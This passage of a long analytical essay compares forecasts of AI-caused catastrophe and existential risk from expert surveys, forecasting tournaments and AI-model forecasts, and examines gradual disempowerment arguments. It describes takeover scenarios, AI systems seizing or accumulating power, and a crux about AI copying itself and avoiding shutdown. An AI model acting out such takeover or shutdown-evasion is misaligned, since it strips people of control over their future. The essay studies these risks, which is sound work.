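The probabilities fall as the events get worse, as they should, but they come from different people, have different deadlines, and fit together poorly. For example, the LEAP experts' answers imply about a 31% chance of the 50-death event by 2035, and Samotsvety gave a 10% chance of a million deaths by 2034. If both were right, about a third of the futures with the 50-death event would also include an AI disaster that killed a million people, which seems far too many. More likely, the Samotsvety forecasters were more worried about AI than the LEAP experts, or counted more wars as AI events.

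Catastrophic social disruption falls somewhere in the middle of the severity scale. Fifty deaths would not destabilize a society, while the death of a tenth of humanity would be much worse than the breakdown of a few economies. Outcomes in this middle range have the least evidence, and panels disagree about them most.

The Delphi experts estimated that, without new measures to reduce the risks, 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030. They put the chance at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18% for the concentration of power. If governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions, the experts expected the chance for dangerous capabilities to fall to about 12%, but they still gave every risk at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophe.

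Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 risks as if they were independent, because one event could fall under several risks and the same conditions could cause many of them. Making that mistake would give a chance of at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, that at least one of them causes a catastrophe by 2030.

Even one of these figures is hard to reconcile with LEAP. A sudden disaster that killed a million people or cost $100 billion would easily meet LEAP's 50-death threshold, so the Delphi probabilities should be lower than LEAP's. Yet the Delphi experts put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone at 21.5% by 2030, while the LEAP figures imply a 16% chance of any AI-driven harm event by 2031.

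Part of the difference may come from the Delphi study counting damage to democracy and other harms that LEAP's question leaves out. The Delphi study also reports averages, which a few very high answers can pull up. And it asked experts to rate only risks in their own field, which they may well overrate.

*Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a post on LessWrong, reports that forecasters gave a 44% chance to an AI disaster costing $1 trillion before 2070. Carlsmith's first four steps end with AI power-seeking that causes more than $1 trillion of damage by 2070, and his probabilities for those steps multiply to 13.5%. If both estimates are roughly right, most trillion-dollar AI disasters would have causes other than power-seeking, such as crime, war or ordinary error.

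### Slow and rapid progress

LEAP's forecasters also answered some questions assuming a particular speed of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or outdo the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Chance that AI causes a global catastrophe (median expert) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
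| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption about speed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress makes the estimated risk five times as high in the long run and more than twelve times as high by 2030. Both optimists and pessimists said this is because fast progress leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. They disagreed more about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

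The middle row depends on how likely the experts thought each scenario was. If progress could only be slow or rapid, the 2% risk by 2050 would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress, because 25% × 5% + 75% × 1% = 2%. Progress could also fall between the two, but readers can use this simplified calculation to adjust the forecast. Someone who accepts the experts' risk estimate for each scenario but thinks rapid progress is 70% likely would get 3.8%.

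Forecasters' record on AI progress is a good reason to move in that direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. All three groups therefore probably gave too little weight to rapid progress, the scenario in which they themselves saw more danger, though this doesn't show that any of them underestimated the danger itself.

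Experts' opinions also vary widely around the medians. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts in LEAP's earlier surveys came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of one related to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute also calculated how much of each expert's estimated risk of catastrophe was related to AI. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

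Forecasters who attributed a large share of the risk to AI argued that it was becoming involved in so much that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. The share therefore depends partly on how catastrophes are classified. According to Cremades, the *One Earth* survey ranked the use of AI in nuclear weapons systems first among its emerging risks, and a nuclear war that such a system helped start could be counted as either an AI catastrophe or a nuclear one.

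Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, count as authoritarian in the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. The other eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada. The median expert and the median superforecaster both expected the number of authoritarian states in the top ten to stay about the same through 2040. But if AI progress is rapid, the median expert saw about a 25% chance of at least four and a 5% chance of at least five.

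This threshold is hard to meet because the index has a category of "hybrid regimes" between democracies and authoritarian states. A country could lose its independent courts and much of its free press without counting as authoritarian. If two of these eight countries did become authoritarian, the political disruption would be on a scale not seen since the 1930s, though it might not kill anyone.

**Cybercrime.** In 2025 the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime, about double the $10.3 billion in 2022. The experts expected the total to keep rising at either speed of AI progress.

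| Losses reported to the FBI (median expert) | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

These forecasts look cautious. Cybercrime losses grew by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025, but the forecasts imply growth of only 14% a year with slow progress and 22% with rapid progress. If losses kept growing at the 2022–2025 rate, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031. Experts gave a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more with rapid progress. The FBI will publish the actual figures every year, so the panel's cybercrime forecasts can be tested much sooner than its forecasts of global catastrophe.

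Experts also expect rapid progress to prevent some deaths. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the report on LEAP's next survey, the median expert expects 500,000 deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. Forecasts of disruption therefore don't measure AI's overall effect on human welfare.

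### When upheaval counts as doom

None of these thresholds requires the damage to be permanent, so none of the forecasts is a P(doom) in the existential sense. To derive one from them, a forecaster has to explain how a disruption could become permanent.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event such as an AI takeover. This matches Toby Ord's description of an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms, which weaken a society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

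Suppose that fake videos have destroyed trust in the news, mass unemployment has emptied the treasury, and banks are losing billions to fraud every month. A cyberattack then shuts down the power grid. A stable country would suffer badly for about a week, but this one might not be able to restore power, feed its cities or get people to obey emergency orders. Even an ordinary attack could have these effects, so an estimate based only on the size of the attack would miss most of the danger.

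This explains why a society might collapse, but not why the collapse would be permanent. A small shock can bring down a weak state, and later generations can still rebuild it. Kasirzadeh includes permanence in the definition of accumulative existential risk, so a forecaster who uses that definition needs a separate reason to expect it.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, supply such a reason. They argue that economies and governments serve people tolerably well mainly because they need people. About 60% of US national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A person can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn a living, and has money to pay for it because somebody needs their work too. The argument then runs as follows:

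1. AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for human labour in almost every job.
2. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that don't, so even reluctant managers hand over decisions.
3. Wages shrink, and with them people's power to influence the economy by spending, striking or refusing to buy.
4. Governments come to live on taxes from AI profits. They have less reason to listen to citizens whose work they no longer need.
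5. Companies that gain from the change use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to reverse.
6. People end up unable to command resources or influence what happens to them.

In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich and the economy booms, but AI systems make more and more of the decisions until almost all economic activity serves purposes that have nothing to do with people. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems also outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet their basic needs.

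Their argument for permanence is historical. Terrible regimes have always depended on people, so those that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. A government whose soldiers, farmers and tax collectors were machines could survive without meeting those needs.

Much depends on how fully AI replaces human labor. If people remain essential for even a modest share of important work, they keep some power because they can stop doing it. Taxes and benefits could keep people rich after they lost their jobs, though Kulveit and colleagues think this would protect their standard of living better than their influence.

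Whether a rich but powerless humanity counts as doomed depends on the definition. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger forecast the chance of extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse required that, for a million years, either world output stay below $1 trillion a year, about 1% of its present level, or the population stay below 1 million. A booming economy run by machines would not meet this definition. One critic expected it to cover only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes that AI takeover might bring.

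### The case for recovery

Many scholars doubt that societies would become permanently powerless without changing course. History supports this doubt, at least for shocks that leave people in charge. Europe recovered from the Black Death, and Germany and Japan became rich democracies within a few decades of losing the Second World War.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe societies moving towards disaster without serious opposition. In both accounts, every feedback loop makes matters worse. For example, workers who lose income also lose influence, which leads them to lose more income. Jedlička argues that people in real societies also resist by organising, striking, voting out governments and changing their minds about what a technology is for. He therefore thinks the two accounts are unlikely to come true as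 written.

He adds that people respond to how they interpret events, as when depositors ruin a sound bank because they believe it is about to fail. By the same logic, a widespread belief that AI is about to make people powerless could start a movement that prevents it.

However, Jedlička expects the conflict over AI to be severe. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect advanced AI to arrive. Someone who accepts his argument should therefore lower their estimate of permanent disempowerment but raise their estimate of disruption.

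There is already some evidence of resistance. In LEAP's survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count as restricting a first release because the models were already out. The suspension shows that a government will step in quickly when it sees a threat to national security, but it is weak evidence of whether one would protect workers from companies that profit from replacing them.

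Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, argues that humanity is "volatile, diverse, and resilient", and that AI systems need energy, components and someone to pay their running costs. People could sabotage those supplies. He suggests studying how past attempts by some people to dominate others turned out, and thinks social scientists are better placed to do this than people who test language models.

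Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection that people would notice and organise. They answer that the pressures reinforce one another, since voters who try to protect their jobs through the state will face companies that already have more influence over it. The disagreement is therefore about whether past recoveries are a fair guide. In every society that recovered, people still grew the food, ran the power stations and served in the army. Those recoveries are strong evidence about a disruption that happens while people still do this work, but much weaker evidence about one that happens after they have stopped.

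### From disruption to existential catastrophe

A forecaster can turn an estimate of disruption into an existential one by multiplying it by the chance that nobody ever reverses the damage:

P(existential catastrophe through disruption) = P(disruption) × P(never reversed, given disruption).

Suppose a civil servant thinks there is a 20% chance that, by 2050, AI will cause mass unemployment and the breakdown of public order in several large countries. Her estimate of existential risk also depends on how likely she thinks this disruption is to lead to an existential catastrophe.

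| Chance that the damage is never reversed | Existential catastrophe through disruption |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 2% |
| 50% | 10% |

If she doubled her estimate of disruption to 40%, every result would double. But moving from the top row to the bottom row multiplies the result by 500, and informed people could defend either. A historian who thinks societies nearly always recover might choose 0.1%, while someone persuaded by Kulveit and colleagues might choose 50%.

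"Never" is also a much stronger condition than "not for a long time". Suppose that a broken society has a 50% chance of recovering in each generation of 25 years. The chance that it has still not recovered is about 6% after a century and about one in a million after 500 years. Any steady chance of recovery, however small, makes recovery almost certain eventually if people survive long enough. So for the damage to be permanent, the chance of recovery must fall almost to zero. The argument about human labour matters so much because it gives a reason why that chance could fall.

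The civil servant can improve her estimate by splitting the 20% according to how much the economy still depends on people. Say that 17 points are for disruptions that happen while it does, with a 0.1% chance of being permanent. The other 3 points are for disruptions that happen after AI has replaced most human work, with a 30% chance:

17% × 0.1% + 3% × 30% = 0.02% + 0.9% = 0.92%.

Almost all of the existential risk comes from less than a sixth of the disruptions. Better evidence about strikes, riots or bank failures in the next few years would hardly change the estimate of that risk, but evidence about how fast AI replaces human work could change it greatly.

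She may also be unsure whose theory is right. If she is 90% confident in the historian's 0.1% and 10% confident in the 50%, she should use the weighted average, which is about 5%. Her total is then about 1%, fifty times what she would get using only the theory she finds more likely.

The multiplication leaves out relative disempowerment, which can happen with no disruption at all. To include it, she has to multiply the 80% chance of no disruption by the chance that people quietly and permanently lose control of their future without one, then add the result. If she puts that second chance at 2%, it adds 1.6 percentage points, more than all the disruptions contribute together. Christiano's 15% for irreversible failures without takeover or mass death could include both failures that follow a disruption and failures that don't. She also can't simply add her total to a separate estimate for loss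 of control, because that estimate may already include a gradual handover of decisions to AI systems.

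## Asking groups: surveys, tournaments and AI forecasters

One person's estimate depends on judgements that another informed person would make differently, such as how likely a broken society is to recover. Researchers therefore collect estimates from many people. Averaging these estimates helps when people make unrelated mistakes, because overestimates offset underestimates, but it doesn't correct a mistake that everyone makes, for example because they all misread a question or because the organisers invited only one kind of person.

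Four projects have collected estimates, using methods that range from a short questionnaire for thousands of AI researchers to AIRO, a set of forecasts by AI models. Two of the projects involved superforecasters, people whose short-range forecasts have proved outstandingly accurate.

| Project | Who answered | Time spent | Contact with other views |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | About 15 minutes | None |
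| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 89 experts and 80 superforecasters | June to October | Debate within and between teams |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics | Eight weeks | Online discussion and video calls |
| AIRO, 2026 | Four AI models | New forecasts every week | Each model searches the web |

### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results. The survey team wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues in 2022. They offered $50 for taking part and described the topic vaguely, so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to answer. Of the 18,459 people with working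 addresses, 15% responded.

Each respondent gave a probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question had three versions, which differed only in the cause and the deadline, and each person saw one at random.

| Cause | Deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
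| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Future AI advances" | Within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are two to three times the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more. The median better reflects what a typical researcher thinks, but it doesn't show that a minority is much more worried.

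Adding a deadline made surprisingly little difference: the mean estimate for the next 100 years is 89% of the mean estimate for all time. Either researchers expect nearly all the danger to come within a century, or many of them paid little attention to the deadline.

### Why loss of control looked likelier than all AI catastrophes together

The version about inability to control AI had a higher median answer than the version about AI advances in general. This ordering can't be right, because every catastrophe that happens because people cannot control advanced AI is also one that AI advances cause, and the general version covers misuse as well. Subtracting the survey's means gives a probability of 16.2% − 19.4%, or −3.2%, for AI catastrophes that happen in some other way.

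The wording is the most likely cause of the gap. Each respondent saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. Versions were assigned at random, so it is unlikely that one group happened to contain more worried people. With samples of this size, chance alone would produce a gap of 3.2 points between the means less than 1% of the time. The 2022 survey had the same pattern, with medians of 5% and 10% and means of 15.7% and 20.5%.

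The medians make the effect look larger than it is. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a slight shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. The mean rose by only about a fifth.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found the same kind of error among professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year, and another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though relations could also break off without an invasion. The invasion gave people a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine. The phrase "human inability to control" AI may have had a similar effect, because it describes how the catastrophe would come about.

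Some researchers may also have misread the question as asking how likely catastrophe would be *if* people could not control AI. Suppose a researcher sees a 30% chance that people lose control of AI and a 40% chance of catastrophe if they do. The correct answer to the survey's question is 30% × 40%, or 12%, but someone who misread it would write 40%. A few such mistakes would be enough to raise the mean by three points.

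The survey therefore can't show how much of researchers' concern is about loss of control. It does suggest that they take that danger seriously, since answers didn't fall when the question left out misuse. Quoting the 10% as researchers' estimate for loss of control could mislead readers without mentioning that researchers gave 5% for AI catastrophes of every kind in the same survey.

Wording had larger effects elsewhere in the survey. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. The two events are nearly the same, because an occupation is more or less a set of tasks.

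The largest wording effect comes from a related study of college graduates, which Grace and colleagues cite as a warning. The graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were almost a million times lower when the researchers first showed them the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X".

If AI researchers are equally suggestible, their median answer of 5% could reflect a belief in a much smaller risk. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers this concern in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. She argues that someone whose real guess was one in a million would probably type 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see why they would type 5%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and had presumably come across other small risks, also gave answers similar to or slightly higher than those of the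 rest. This is a good defence of the median as a record of what researchers believe, but it doesn't show which way of asking gives the more accurate number.

### Who answered and what they had in mind

About 85% of the researchers invited did not respond. If those who fear AI were more likely to take part, the results would overstate researchers' concern. AI Impacts has two good reasons to doubt that this explains the 5% median. First, 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few people quit over the questions about extinction. Second, some respondents said they had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, which committed campaigners would not say, and their median was also 5%.

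The second finding also suggests that a good part of the survey records first reactions, since people who could barely remember thinking about the subject gave the same median as everyone else. An article in Scientific American, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, objects that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea. AI Impacts notes that half of the respondents rated everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. That makes it less likely that the survey steered them towards extinction, but people with no real opinion may still give a percentage because the survey asks for one.

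Smaller response biases affect the results in both directions. Women responded at about two thirds of the average rate and expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia also responded less often than average, but gave higher estimates of the chance of extinction or disempowerment.

It is harder to know which outcome respondents had in mind. Someone who expects people to live comfortably in a world run by machines could give the same answer as someone who expects everybody to die. In written comments, some respondents mentioned dangers other than extinction, and AI Impacts accepts that literal extinction may make up only a small part of the total. The common claim that "AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction" is therefore a misquotation.

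Researchers showed much broader concern about social harms. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various developments deserve over the next thirty years.

| Development | Respondents with "substantial" or "extreme" concern |
|---|---|
| Spread of false information | 86% |
| Manipulation of public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| Dangerous groups making powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
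| Authoritarian rulers using AI to control people | 73% |
| Worse economic inequality | 71% |

These percentages are shares of the people surveyed, not probabilities. A researcher could be very concerned about false information because it is certain to spread, even if it never brings down a government. Another could be equally concerned about engineered viruses because they could kill millions, even if that is unlikely. The survey has no estimate for catastrophic social disruption to compare with its 5% for extinction and disempowerment.

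### Later surveys

In the 2024 edition of the AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 10%, according to Globaïa's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory*, a website that gathers statistics about AI. Globaïa describes this as a doubling since 2023, but the 2023 survey produced medians of both 5% and 10%, depending on the version of the question. The doubling is evidence of increased worry among researchers only if the 2023 and 2024 medians come from the same version.

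In a survey reported in November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% preferred faster progress. Opinion appears to have changed a lot, which would be unsurprising after the events of 2026, but the two surveys asked different questions and the 2023 one did not offer stopping as an option.

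Neither result can substitute for an estimate of P(doom). A researcher who puts the risk at 2% might want a slowdown because 2% seems far too high for a risk to everyone. Another might put it at 15% and still want faster progress because AI could cure diseases that kill millions.

Who is surveyed can matter more than any of this. In February 2026, 59 people at an event connected with effective altruism, a movement with many members who work on reducing existential risk, gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. That is five times the AI Impacts median for a very similar outcome, even though the attendees' question had an earlier deadline. People who believe the risk is high are more likely to go to such events, and everyone who goes hears more arguments for that view. A survey of attendees can't separate these two effects.

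### The 2022 tournament

People answering a questionnaire don't hear objections to their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to fix this with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that 169 forecasters went through four stages between June and October 2022. They first made forecasts alone. Experts and superforecasters then worked in separate teams, joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded people for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy.

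The forecasters gave separate estimates for a global catastrophe caused by AI and for extinction.

| Median forecast for AI by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction | 3% | 0.4% |

The experts thought a catastrophe was six times as likely as the superforecasters did, and extinction more than seven times as likely. Dividing each group's extinction estimate by its catastrophe estimate gives 25% for the experts and 20% for the superforecasters. These ratios are rough because they come from medians, but they suggest that the groups nearly agreed on how often a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would kill everyone. They disagreed mainly about whether AI would ever cause such a disaster.

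Much of the public argument is about the final step, such as how an AI could reach the last survivors on remote islands. Settling that question would have done little to close the gap between these forecasters. They would have had to agree on how AI could kill the first 800 million people.

Both forecasts include misuse and exclude a takeover that leaves nearly everyone alive, so neither measures loss of control. That means the 12% can't be compared directly with the 10% that AI researchers gave for catastrophe caused by an inability to control AI.

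Months of argument hardly changed either group's estimates. Individual answers also differed so widely that no average, including the median, describes what the group believes. With seven people who put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero left out, the 5th percentile of the answers was about one in a million and the 95th percentile was 37%.

Critics blamed the lack of agreement on the forecasters spending too little time on AI, which was only one of many topics, and on the organisers not recruiting the right experts. The tournament also ended in 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

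### The adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller, more intensive study that dealt with both complaints. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two of them experts on the subject, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. It recruited the worried experts mostly through the effective altruism community and Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

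| Median participant | Hours of work | Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 31 | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 80 | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The concerned group's median fell from 250 times the sceptics' median to 167 times, and many participants said that the project's arguments had not caused this small change. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so a lack of understanding doesn't explain why the gap stayed so large.

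One commenter on the study argued that if careful people with nothing at stake spend weeks on the concerned group's argument and remain unmoved, the argument is probably weaker than the group thinks. A participant replied that the institute had picked these superforecasters for their scepticism, so failing to persuade them was much weaker evidence than failing to persuade randomly chosen ones would be. The commenter answered that the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had not been picked for scepticism and had hardly moved either.

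That is a fair answer, but the same test counts against the sceptics, whose arguments failed to persuade 11 well-informed people who were also a selected group. The study is stronger evidence that neither side has a decisive argument than that one side is right.

The participants' views also seem to have been influenced partly by their peers. Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds about AI. This is sensible if those peers are well informed, but it also means that 11 similar answers from one community are much weaker evidence than 11 independent judgements.

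#### A narrow definition of catastrophe

The low numbers depend partly on the study's narrow definition of existential catastrophe, which covered only extinction and a collapse lasting a million years. The commenter who expected it to capture about a quarter of the existential catastrophes from AI takeover described several cases that it would miss:

- AI systems seize power violently and kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people. They then leave the survivors a tiny share of the world's resources, which is still enough for them to live well.
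- AI systems gain control of an AI company and then of a powerful country. They gather influence through trade and diplomacy, and at no point does killing large numbers of people help them.
- AI systems negotiate for legal rights, compete peacefully and end up owning almost everything.

People would permanently lose control of their future in all three cases, while the economy would probably boom. The commenter accepted that some readers may not find the last two so bad, because everyone now alive could live out a full life.

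The institute replied that it had wanted a definition closer to Toby Ord's, which includes an inescapable dystopia, but could not find a satisfactory way to decide whether one had happened. Its advisers from the concerned side had thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the danger. The dispute shows that a precise question can miss part of the risk. Forecasters ask about population and output because these are easy to measure, so their results omit any loss of control that leaves both intact.

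The concerned group probably didn't share the commenter's view. If it had, its 20% would imply a total of about 80% for existential catastrophe. The group also gave a median probability of 32% that more than 60% of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100, which suggests that most of its worry was about futures in which very many people die.

#### Broader harms over a thousand years

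The two groups came much closer together when the institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a much longer time.

| What AI causes | Period | Concerned group | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | By 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| More than 60% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| Extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being | Next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

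The last row changes both the event and the deadline, so it isn't obvious which change brought the groups together. A rough calculation suggests that both did. If the sceptics' 30% were spread perfectly evenly over the thousand years, the part that fell before 2100 would be

1 − 0.7^(77/1000) = 2.7%.

On that assumption, widening the event raises the sceptics' estimate from 0.12% to 2.7%, a factor of about 23. Extending the deadline then raises it to 30%, a factor of about 11.

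The groups differed widely on timing even though they agreed about the technology. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would exceed human mental performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas, and the median in the concerned group was 88%. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group said 2045 and the sceptics said 2450.

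The sceptics expected people to remain in charge for centuries after machines could outthink them at nearly everything. Some argued that physical abilities would still matter and that many less common tasks would still need humans. They also assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group used as its precedent the large animals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.

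These two groups would look similar in a list of P(doom) values without deadlines, but their estimates have very different implications for someone deciding whether to act this decade.

#### Questions that could change minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents by an expected 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points, or about 5%.

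This is partly because two people who both expected one observation to settle their dispute would already have to take each other's views quite seriously, so they would disagree less to begin with. Economic growth from AI and progress in many AI abilities, which people often argue about, turned out to be weak cruxes.

The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about whether alignment research would succeed. The sceptics distrusted arguments with many steps and wanted to see lethal technologies or AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is closer to the evidence the sceptics wanted. An alignment method that worked on paper might reassure the concerned group but barely change the sceptics' views.

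### Familiarity with the arguments

Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested whether experts disagree because some of them don't know the arguments. Field asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety and how they reacted to common objections. Their answers fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent people may not be able to control.

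Most of the experts (78%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that money and computing power help with almost any goal, which is the usual reply to LeCun. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

People who find AI risk silly rarely study its vocabulary, so scepticism could cause unfamiliarity with the subject rather than result from it. The adversarial collaboration gives some reason to prefer this explanation. Its sceptics put in a median of 80 hours and could explain the other side's arguments, yet their estimate stayed at about one in a thousand. Unfamiliarity can't account for these sceptics' low estimates, though it may well account for some of those in a quick survey of busy researchers.

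### Forecasts by AI models

Human panels are slow and expensive, and their members get tired. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began to publish forecasts made entirely by AI models. According to the project page for its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches every week, reads what it finds, and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources.

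AIRO uses the four models that score highest on an index of general ability, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. The published forecast is the median of the four, which is the average of the middle two.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the first results with the LEAP experts' answers to similar questions a few months earlier.

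| Global catastrophe | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The AI models' estimate of the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 is three times the human experts'. Their estimates for all other catastrophes are similar, since subtracting the AI-caused risk from the total leaves 2.5% for AIRO and 2.2% for the experts. Medians don't subtract exactly, but AIRO's higher total seems to come almost entirely from AI.

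The forecasts also suggest when the danger might peak. AIRO puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe within twelve months at only 0.01%.

| Period | Added probability | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 to September 2027 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| September 2027 to the end of 2030 | 0.46% | 0.14% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 5.5% | 0.28% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 6.3% | 0.13% |

In the same month, Paul Christiano gave a 4% chance of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control within a year, which is 400 times AIRO's figure. Much of that gap could exist because the two forecasts cover different events. AI systems could permanently escape human control next spring without killing a tenth of humanity by September. Still, anyone who accepts both numbers has to believe that irreversible loss of control almost never leads to mass death within the first few months.

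The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The middle two averaged 6% and neither can exceed 7.5%, so both must be at least 4.5%, which makes Opus 5 the outlier. If AIRO had used only Opus 5, it would have reported slightly less risk than the human experts did.

Agreement between the other three is weaker evidence than it looks, because all four models come from two companies and learned from much of the same text. They can also find the same sources, including the human forecasts that AIRO is meant to supplement. If each model reads the LEAP report and adjusts the experts' numbers upwards, four similar answers provide little more evidence than one. The institute trusts the models mainly because they are accurate on short-range questions, where the best of them caught up with superforecasters in July 2026.

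AIRO's advantage over any human panel is that the same forecasters can answer the same questions every week, so a change in the result can't come from different people taking part. The result can still change when the models do, because a new model replaces an old one whenever it scores higher on the index. If a model like GPT-6 Astra replaced Opus 5, the forecast for 2050 would jump even if nothing in the world had changed.

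The models also forecast how their answers would change if AI improved faster than expected. Each model first predicted the highest score any AI would reach on the index by March 2027. When it assumed a score at the 75th percentile of that prediction, its estimate of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4, which would take the 0.47% to roughly 0.7%. So half a year of faster progress changes the forecast much less than switching models does.

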